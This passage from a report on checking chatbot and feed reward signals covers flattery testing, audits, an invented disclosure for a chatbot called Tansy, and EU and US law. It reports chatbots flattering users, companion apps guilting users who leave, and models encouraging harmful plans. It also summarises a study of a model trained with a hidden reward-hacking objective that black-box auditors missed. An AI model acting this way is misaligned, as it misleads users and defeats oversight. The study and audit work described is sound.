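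Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on views of more than a thousand news sources. They estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. This fall matters for one of the experiment's main findings on content, that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

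A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. During the experiment, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 59.1 per cent of the chronological feed's. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, they lowered its average by about 13 per cent. Without them, the share would have been about 68 per cent of the chronological feed's (59.1 / 0.87), or 32 per cent below it. Facebook's usual ranking would then still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the published figure suggests. This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and election rumours may have changed the supply of it.

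The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different ranking might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they stood by their conclusions. Their reply is correct, but in making it they concede that the study doesn't describe Facebook's usual ranking, which is what most readers wanted to know about.

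Meta told the journal *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The timing and exact effect of most of the 63 changes remain unknown. Bagchi and colleagues note that academics register an experiment's design in advance, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company could therefore improve its ranking algorithm while it knew researchers were watching. The team did not show that Meta had this motive, and the election is enough to explain the changes.

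### Reordering the feed from outside

Browser extensions now let researchers change a feed themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model scored the political posts in each feed for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved the highest-scoring posts down for one group and showed more of them to another.

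After a week of altered feeds, people who saw fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. These estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly, although a larger study might have detected a change.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit at once. Some moved constructive posts up. Others replaced political posts with ones that supporters of both parties might like, or added news from credible sources. The study followed 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternative rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. This is a very small effect, though it included a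 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties.

The results for time spent are more direct evidence of what the platforms optimise. Average active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's own ranking had already maximised the time these people spent, no other ranking could have raised it. The study therefore contradicts the strongest version of a common accusation against X, that its ranking maximises time spent, at least for desktop users.

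This does not contradict weaker versions of the claim. X may have been trying to maximise time and doing it badly, or it may have been maximising something else, such as replies or use of its phone app, which the extension could not alter. The fall on Facebook is consistent with a feed optimised for time, but also with a feed that people liked better. Participants did report slightly worse experiences under the new rankings, mainly under the one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

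### Sending a chatbot the same message a thousand times

Chatbots are easier to test than social media feeds in one respect. Anyone can send a chatbot the same message a thousand times, in a new conversation each time, and count how often it flatters the user. A test of a feed can't be repeated exactly, because the available posts change by the minute.

Suppose one version of a chatbot flatters in 30 per cent of its answers to a message and the next version in 40 per cent. With 200 answers from each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 19 percentage points. With 1,000 from each, it is about 6 to 14. These intervals apply only to that message, so a tester who wants to measure flattery in general does better to send a few hundred different messages several times each.

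A tester also needs a standard for what counts as flattery, since agreeing with a user is often right. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, avoided having to judge who was right in a quarrel by describing moral conflicts to 11 models, once from each person's side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. A chatbot that sides with whoever is typing can't be following a consistent view of the quarrel, whoever is right.

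One test for engagement-seeking is how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports that popular companion apps answered more than a third of farewells with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. This is good evidence about the apps' behaviour, and users can repeat the test, but it is weaker evidence about how the apps were trained. For example, the Meta chatbot that learned from heart reactions to say "bye" too often would probably have passed this test.

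Comparing two versions of a product can mislead when every test question has the same correct answer. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was nearly always right and the June version nearly always wrong, which looked like a collapse in ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number tested was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", whatever the number.

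Tests of flattery can fail in the same way. If every user in the test is mistaken, a chatbot that contradicts everybody gets a perfect score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose messages with claims that the models should have corrected or qualified, so their results can't show whether a model with a low score for inappropriate agreement also disputes true claims. A comparison between versions should include users who are right and report both kinds of error.

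### The tested chatbot and the one people use

Chatbots are also harder to test from outside because researchers and ordinary users often reach the model in different ways. Researchers usually send messages through the developer interface, which lets a program query the model directly, because it is cheap and fast. Most people use the app, which may add a system prompt and memories of the user, or send some conversations to a different model. A result that is accurate for the developer interface may therefore not hold for the app.

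Memory is the largest gap in this kind of testing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user can make a chatbot more likely to flatter, but a tester with a new account would not see this. Testers can invent profiles, including those of vulnerable people, but they have to guess which kinds of user the chatbot treats differently. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot gave harmful encouragement to only 2 per cent of users, so a tester who invented ordinary profiles would have missed it.

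Silent updates create the same problem that Facebook's emergency changes created for the election study. If a test takes a month and the company changes the model halfway through, the average result describes neither version. To detect such changes, a tester can send a fixed set of messages every day. If the company offers developers a dated version that it promises not to change, the tester can also send the messages to that version. If the app's answers shift and the dated version's do not, something in the app has changed.

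A tester who saw the behaviour change still would not know what caused it. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, it changed the system prompt and the model within a day or so of each other, so an outsider who then measured less flattery could have attributed the drop to either change. A company can edit a system prompt within minutes, so a sudden improvement in behaviour is poor evidence that it has changed how it trains the model.

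### The same answers from different rewards

Even a perfect test of the finished product would leave the reward signals uncertain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers start from the same model, which is equally likely to flatter a user or give careful advice. One rewards users' thumbs ratings and the other rewards the preferences of paid raters. As in the earlier example, if flattery's reward is 1 point higher and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 1, flattery becomes 2.7 times as common as careful advice.

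| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer's lead on thumbs ratings × weight | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | Not used |
| Flattering answer's lead with paid raters × weight | Not used | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Total lead | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering answers per careful answer, if β is 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A tester with unlimited time could measure the ratio of 2.7 exactly, but would not learn which developer had made the chatbot. A third developer might get the same ratio with a system prompt that asked for warmth and encouragement. Even a tester who knew which signals went into the reward would be uncertain of their weights, because doubling every weight and β together leaves all the answers unchanged.

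Such a test still provides some evidence, though usually not much. Suppose 80 per cent of chatbots trained on thumbs ratings would fail a certain test for flattery, and so would 60 per cent of other chatbots. If a tester thought beforehand that there was a 50 per cent chance a chatbot had been trained on thumbs ratings, a failure would raise that chance to only 57 per cent.

Messages on which the signals differ are more informative. For example, Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while Community Alignment's raters did not. A chatbot that flatters people mainly on those subjects therefore seems more likely to have been trained on users' choices than on paid raters' choices. But paid raters vary, and a developer may have hired some who like agreement as much as users do.

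An unusual habit can be better evidence of what a chatbot was trained on than flattery, which can come from thumbs ratings, paid raters or system prompts. Few causes would make a chatbot say "bye" to someone who isn't leaving, so an outsider who noticed this habit could reasonably suspect training on end-of-conversation reactions. But the outsider would need to know that such training can have this effect, which is public knowledge only because Meta's researchers published their experiment.

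How much a behavioural test can settle depends on what the company has claimed. OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Testers can check this directly by describing the same quarrel to the model from each side, and a high rate of siding with the user would show that the product falls short. Behaviour alone can't settle whether OpenAI keeps its commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site". If ChatGPT pleaded with users to stay, it could have been rewarded for longer conversations or have imitated clingy characters in fiction. If it let them go politely, OpenAI could still be choosing between versions by how often people came back.

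### What access to the training data added

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied how much auditors gain from more access. The team, led by researchers at Anthropic, gave a language model the hidden objective of writing answers with whatever features reward models supposedly score too highly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had learned the general objective and not just the specific behaviours it was trained on.

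Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the answers, as an outsider would, and did not find it.

All four teams could see the odd behaviour. But chocolate in a savoury recipe could be a joke, a mistake or the result of bad training data, and the recipe contains no reference to reward models. A team with the training data could search it for "reward model" and find the invented documents, which connected the chocolate to the other oddities.

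Only one team lacked the extra access, so its failure may partly reflect bad luck or less skill. The three successful teams had the model's parameters as well as the data, and used tools for examining its internal activity, so their success doesn't show what they could have done with the data alone. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the training data included documents that explained the objective. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns from many ratings, none of which describes the resulting behaviour. An auditor with that data might struggle to predict the ratings' effect, but could establish that the developer had used them.

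## Writing a reward disclosure that outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn little about a chatbot's rewards from its behaviour alone. A developer that wants people to believe its account of those rewards therefore has to publish facts that outsiders can't work out, and let somebody check those facts against its training records.

### What earlier templates asked for

*A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) sorts what a feed's owner could disclose into documentation, data, code and research. The documentation category includes two items that few companies publish: a log of all major changes, and a notice when the feed is running under emergency "break-glass" settings. Such a notice would have warned readers of the 2020 election study that Facebook's ranking was not in its usual state. The paper also points out that documentation alone doesn't allow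 independent oversight.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for systems that keep changing in response to feedback. It covers basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people affected, the implementation, the evaluation and plans for maintenance. Developers list the metrics in the reward separately from those they use only to tune the system and those they only monitor. That separation would have helped at Facebook, which used its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric both to shape the ranking and to decide which fixes to launch.

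Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from August 2022 that let people flag bad answers for later training. The questions included whether Meta judged the chatbot by conversation length, how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take it offline, and who could veto its release. However, most questions in the Reward Report template call for prose answers, so a developer could complete a report without giving a single weight. Developers also supply the answers themselves.

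*Better Feeds* (2025), a guide by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends design transparency, user choices and assessments of long-term impact. Long-term assessments matter because a long test can reverse the result of a short one, as Facebook found.

A disclosure for chatbots can borrow the log of changes, the separation of metrics and the long-term tests from social media. It also needs a better measure of each signal's influence than its weight, and a check by someone outside the company.

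### What to put in each field

The disclosure should begin with the model's version and the dates it was in use, because a model such as GPT-4o can change several times in a year.

The disclosure should next list every user-feedback signal, define it, and describe every way it affects the product. Describing every way matters because a signal can shape a chatbot without being a reward. Meta, for example, used thumbs-ups to select training examples for its character chatbots but never as a reward. The list should include signals the company records but doesn't use, so that readers can tell them from signals the company forgot to mention.

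Definitions are necessary because names can mislead. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's AI agent, which receives a message that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press, so safety can't be the only criterion.

A definition should also include any exemptions. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of X's August code, found that X's check for coordinated reply spam skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and never labels replies from accounts with the grey badge X gives to governments. X published these rules in the code but left them out of its announcement. A chatbot developer might similarly count thumbs ratings only from paying users, which would change whose preferences the model is trained on.

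For each reward signal, the disclosure should then give its share of the variation in the total reward, since a raw weight ignores how widely the signal's scores vary. If S is the weighted total before the drift penalty, the share of a signal r with weight w is:

share = w × Cov(r, S) / Var(S)

Var(S) measures how much the total varies between answers to the same prompt. Cov(r, S), the covariance, is large when answers that score well on the signal also tend to score well in total. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, even when signals overlap, and a signal has a negative share if answers that score well on it tend to score badly in total. A developer should report the shares for the start and end of training, because a signal stops having an effect once every answer earns full marks on it. The developer should also disclose the strength of the drift penalty and the amount of data behind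 each reward model, because both affect how far the model can move towards a flawed reward.

The field on launch decisions should state every metric, the length of the tests, the number of versions tested and the rule for settling conflicting evidence. In April 2025, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company would act on its testers' doubts or its A/B test results.

To show what each signal does, the developer has to train the model without it and publish the difference. OpenAI did not do this for its thumbs reward. Removing signals one at a time can miss the effects of combinations, but testing every combination of ten signals would need 1,024 training runs. A reasonable compromise is to train the full version, ten versions that each lack one signal, and one that lacks all ten. If each run took as much computing as Meta's heart experiment, the 12 runs would occupy 256 processors for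 12 to 24 days.

The log should date and explain each change, including changes to the system prompt. X's bulk update of September 2025 did not date its individual changes. Gilbert and colleagues also want developers to name in advance the events that would trigger a new report, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold.

Finally, the disclosure should name whoever compared it with the production system and give the date, the records they saw and the parts they did not check. When Musk promised an outside check of X's code, he did not name an auditor. Beside this entry, the developer should list what it has withheld and why. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot judge whether trade secrecy or security justifies a particular gap in X's release.

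### A complete example for an invented chatbot

The chatbot Tansy 2.3 and all the figures in its disclosure are invented. The disclosure covers the version in use from 9 June 2026 and starts with what the company records about its users.

| User-feedback signal | Definition | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Up or down on one answer; users rate 0.8% of answers | A model of these ratings supplies a reward; also a launch metric |
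| Side-by-side choice | The user picks the better of two answers | Supplies 30% of the comparisons behind the helpfulness model; paid raters supply the rest |
| Next-day return | The user sends a message on the following calendar day | Launch metric only |
| Conversation length | Messages sent before a 30-minute gap | None in training or launches |

The reward has three parts:

| Reward signal | Weight | Spread | Share at start of training | Share at end |
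|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.6 | 63% | 55% |
| Safety | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3% | 2% |
| Predicted thumbs | 0.2 | 2.0 | 34% | 43% |

Predicted thumbs have only 9 per cent of the total weight but account for about a third of the variation at the start. Multiplying each signal's weight by its spread gives 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.2 for safety and 0.4 for thumbs. Thumbs have a correlation of 0.5 with helpfulness and −0.25 with safety, while helpfulness and safety are uncorrelated. The thumbs signal therefore contributes 0.4² + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6) − (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.02 for safety, for a total of 0.76, and 0.26 / 0.76 is 34 per cent.

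Safety's overall share is small because most prompts are harmless, and every answer to a harmless prompt gets nearly the same safety score. On prompts the company classes as risky, safety's share is 61 per cent. The thumbs row understates users' influence, because their choices also helped to train the helpfulness model.

The company trained three more versions to measure the effect of the feedback:

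| Result | Released version | Without thumbs | Without users' choices | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim | 14% | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| Disputes a true claim | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Encourages a harmful plan (simulated vulnerable users) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Users who return the next day | 31.0% | 30.6% | 30.9% | 30.5% |

The first three rows each use 2,000 test conversations per version, and the last uses A/B tests with 500,000 users per version. The remaining fields are short:

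| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Drift penalty | β = 0.05 |
| Data | 4 million thumbs ratings; 600,000 comparisons |
| Launch decision | Six versions tested for 28 days on thumbs ratings and next-day returns. A rise of more than 2 points in agreement with false claims, compared with the previous release, blocks a launch |
| Long-term test | 1% of users keep the version without thumbs for a year; first results due June 2027 |
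| Log | 9 June: released 2.3 and cut the thumbs weight from 0.3 to 0.2, because testers found 2.2 flattering. 2 July: shortened the system prompt; no new training |
| New report due | At the next training run, or if agreement with false claims passes 16% |
| Outside check | A named auditor recomputed the shares from the training logs and confirmed on 11 June and 1 September that the servers ran the model from that run. The auditor did not check the A/B tests |
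| Withheld | Methods for detecting coordinated ratings. The auditor read them and agreed with the reason |

These figures show readers what the company gained and gave up by using the thumbs reward. The reward raised next-day returns by 0.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), but it also raised agreement with false claims by 5 points (3 to 7) and more than doubled the rate at which the chatbot encouraged simulated vulnerable users in harmful plans. Many readers would think the gain too small to justify the harm, a view they could not have reached from a statement that the company "balances user feedback with other signals".

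The intervals account for chance differences between test conversations or users, but not between training runs. Two runs with identical rewards can produce slightly different models, so a careful developer would train each version more than once.

Anyone with an account could check part of this disclosure by sending Tansy similar messages and comparing what they find with the first column of the results table. The other three columns describe models that the public never used, so readers would have to rely on someone with access to them.

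### Who could check it

An auditor with the training logs could check the most. These logs can record the prompts, the answers and the score from each reward signal, so the auditor could recompute each signal's share and look for signals missing from the disclosed list. The auditor could also restart training from a saved copy of the model and check whether a few steps produce roughly the same model as they did the first time.

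The auditor would compare hashes to connect the logs with the product. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. If the model at the end of the logged run has the same hash as the model on the servers, the company can't have trained it further in between. The servers might still add a system prompt, memories or a second model that picks between answers, so the auditor would have to inspect those separately.

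Such an auditor is hard to find. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) explains that the auditor would need access to trade secrets, rare technical expertise and strong security, and that often no candidate is trusted by both the company and its users. When Stray and colleagues published their menu in 2022, they knew of no good example of a completed recommender system audit. Researchers cited by Bekavac and Mayer warn of "audit-washing", in which an audit without a concrete method gives a company unearned credibility.

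Vetted researchers, who get access to a company's data for an approved project, can study effects better. With the dates in Tansy's log, they could compare conversations before and after the company cut the weight on thumbs ratings, including separately for teenagers or people in distress. But other things may have changed on the same day, so researchers would also need the comparison versions to attribute a difference to the reward. An approved project also covers only one question, and approving it doesn't certify the rest of the disclosure.

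A sworn statement makes a named person answerable if it is false, though it adds no evidence of its own. It is most useful for matters that leave no trace in a training log, such as whether executives chose between versions based on how often users returned. Its value depends on what the signer knows. Before OpenAI found the source of the goblins, an honest executive could have mistakenly sworn that the "Nerdy" reward affected only that style.

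In *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (2023), written shortly after Twitter released its code, Daniel Kang and three colleagues proposed a check that needs no trusted person. Twitter would publish a commitment, similar to a hash, that identifies its ranking model without revealing it. For a given user and post, it would then publish the model's output with a zero-knowledge proof, a small file showing that the committed model produced that output from those inputs. Anyone could verify the proof on a standard laptop in 8.4 milliseconds, without seeing the model's parameters.

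A user who suspected Twitter of burying a post could ask for proofs for that post and the others in the feed, then compare the scores. The proposal covers only the ranking model, and Kang and colleagues say the rest of the feed would need other cryptographic tools. For a chatbot, the proposal could show that the company had not secretly swapped one model for another, but not how the company had trained either model.

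Waiwitlikhit, Kang and colleagues extended the method to training. The developer first commits to its dataset and uses public random numbers to fix the order of the examples. It then proves that each step of training followed from the one before, and publishes a commitment to the finished model. An outsider can then request a calculation on the hidden data or model, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. For a chatbot, the outsider could ask what share of the variation in reward came from predicted thumbs, and the answer would not expose anyone's ratings.

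The team demonstrated this on small systems. An audit could cost as little as $10 for a film recommender and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. At the faster speed, a million images would take 550 days on the same hardware. That image model has a few million parameters, whereas large chatbots have billions. Reinforcement learning would add work because the proof would also have to cover how every answer was written and scored.

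Even a complete proof would not show that the data were genuine. A company could invent a file of ratings, commit to it, and prove that it had trained on that file. The method also reveals the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret.

| Means of checking | What it could establish about a training run | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor with training logs | Which signals entered the reward, their shares, and whether the trained model is the one on the servers | Whether the logs are complete and the auditor independent |
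| Vetted researchers | How conversations changed after a dated change to the rewards | Which change was responsible, without comparison versions |
| Sworn statement | Who is answerable for the account | Whether the account is true |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model came from the committed data and method | Whether the data were genuine; in the 2024 tests, far too slow for a large chatbot |

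For a chatbot trained today, the practical choice is for the developer to give an auditor the logs and provide a sworn statement about launch decisions. The developer can still use one easy technique from cryptography by publishing a hash of each model and its training log on the day of release. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but an auditor who arrived a year later could use it to check whether the company had altered the files since.

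### Objections to publishing

Companies worry that people will manipulate any system they understand. X gave that reason for withholding the prompts behind its spam labels. Feeds are more exposed to manipulation than chatbots because authors compete for places in a feed and can rewrite their posts to suit the weights. Chatbot users don't compete this way, and they can already see the thumbs buttons. A group could still rate answers in bad faith to influence the next version, and publishing the share would help it estimate its chances. That is a reason to withhold the methods for catching such groups, as Tansy's company does, but a weak reason to withhold the share.

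The developer has more to gain from cheating than its users do. If it knows which flattery test it will have to publish, it can train the model on similar messages and improve the score without making the chatbot more honest elsewhere. An auditor can make this harder by writing new test messages for each release and publishing them only afterwards.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. A competitor could read Tansy's results and learn how useful thumbs ratings are without paying for the training runs. But to copy the product, it would also need the ratings, the reward models and the instructions to raters, which the disclosure would not give it. Meta's researchers published the weights and results of their heart experiment, so at least one large company has judged some of this safe to release. A company can share more revealing details with the auditor alone. Stray and colleagues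 expect that a good audit could provide most of the benefits of open code and user data without making either public.

Some of the secrecy has less to do with competitors than with embarrassment. Stray and colleagues report that Meta executives worried about "giving away too much" after outsiders used its data to find things that reflected badly on the company. Embarrassment isn't a good reason to withhold a result, and an outside auditor would be better placed than the company to judge whether a result is a real trade secret or just embarrassing.

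Privacy is a strong reason to withhold conversations and individual ratings, and sometimes the trained model, which can retain traces of them. It hardly applies to Tansy's tables, which contain only totals and averages, except where groups are small. A company can protect small groups by adding random noise to the published counts, a technique called differential privacy, but the noise distorts the smallest counts most. Noise of about 10 people is negligible in a count of 70,000 but could easily hide a rise from 70 to 80 in the number of users showing signs of psychosis. For such small groups, it is better to publish tests on simulated users and let an auditor see the real counts in a secure setting.

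Published numbers can also mislead the public, as X's weights did when readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Shares of variation would be misread too. A headline might report Tansy's table as "Chatbot training only 3 per cent about safety". It would help to first give the results of training without each signal, since "agrees with 14 false claims in 100 instead of 9" needs little explanation. Some readers will still get the numbers wrong, but others can correct them, as they did with Twitter's code, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check a guess about what it means by weighing long-term satisfaction "heavily".

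### What the law requires in December 2026

No law described here requires a developer to publish anything like Tansy's disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest. It regulates online platforms and search engines and puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties do not yet apply.

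Article 27 looks the most relevant to reward signals. It requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria for what they suggest. Freshfields' *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the article doesn't apply to search engines, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT as one. Platforms also don't have to list every parameter or give individual weights, so X could have met this duty without publishing its table of weights.

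The classification could still change. Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid, partly because it stores what users type and hosts custom versions they build. If regulators treated those parts as an online platform, Article 27 might cover how ChatGPT recommends custom versions. It would be much harder to argue that a reward used in training is a "main parameter" of a recommender system.

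Article 38 requires very large search engines that use a recommender system to offer an option that isn't based on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to draw conclusions about someone. For ChatGPT, that might mean search results that don't use its memory of the user. That option would not remove tendencies the model learned from millions of other people's ratings.

Article 40 is the most promising of the three for checking rewards. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithmic system works and how the company tests it. Vetted researchers can request non-public data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to mental well-being. According to Freshfields, such requests could extend to training datasets and technical documentation. Bekavac and Mayer add that the article neither mentions nor excludes source code. A researcher studying users'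 mental health could therefore ask OpenAI for results from versions trained with and without a thumbs reward. OpenAI could object that the request would expose trade secrets, and nobody has yet tested how regulators would settle such a dispute over a chatbot.

It also isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these powers cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people in the EU who use its search function at 159.1 million, but most ChatGPT use is not search. It is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, because the DSA extends risk assessments to a service's "related systems". The same model can write both search and chat answers, so it would be hard to assess the search function properly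 without considering how OpenAI trained the model.

A company that resists disclosure can be fined. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including one concerning researchers' access to data. The risk of gaming gives a company less legal protection than the comment in X's code might suggest. Onyx Digital Intelligence found no exemption for it in the rules on explaining recommendations and restrictions to users. On that reading, X could lawfully withhold its prompts only because the rules never required it to disclose them. The nearest exception lets a company ask for changes to a researcher's data request if granting it would create a serious security weakness.

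The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers "what the model is designed to optimise for" (Annex XI). That should include the main reward signals. But developers have to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities only on request, and they do not have to publish it. They do have to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for that summary requires them to state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model, but not whether users' approval served as a reward.

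American states have started by regulating companion chatbots, and their laws focus on warnings and emergencies. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. New York's 2025 law requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. Under either law, an operator that followed the procedure and sent the reminders could still train a companion to maximise conversation length without telling anyone.

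The US Federal Trade Commission can demand answers that these state laws do not require. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. It is one of the few bodies that can require a company to describe a chatbot's rewards under oath. However, the answers go to the agency, which may publish only a summary or nothing at all.

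The Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers. This gives a voluntary disclosure some legal force, because a developer that published Tansy's tables with false figures could face an investigation. The same risk gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises over precise figures.
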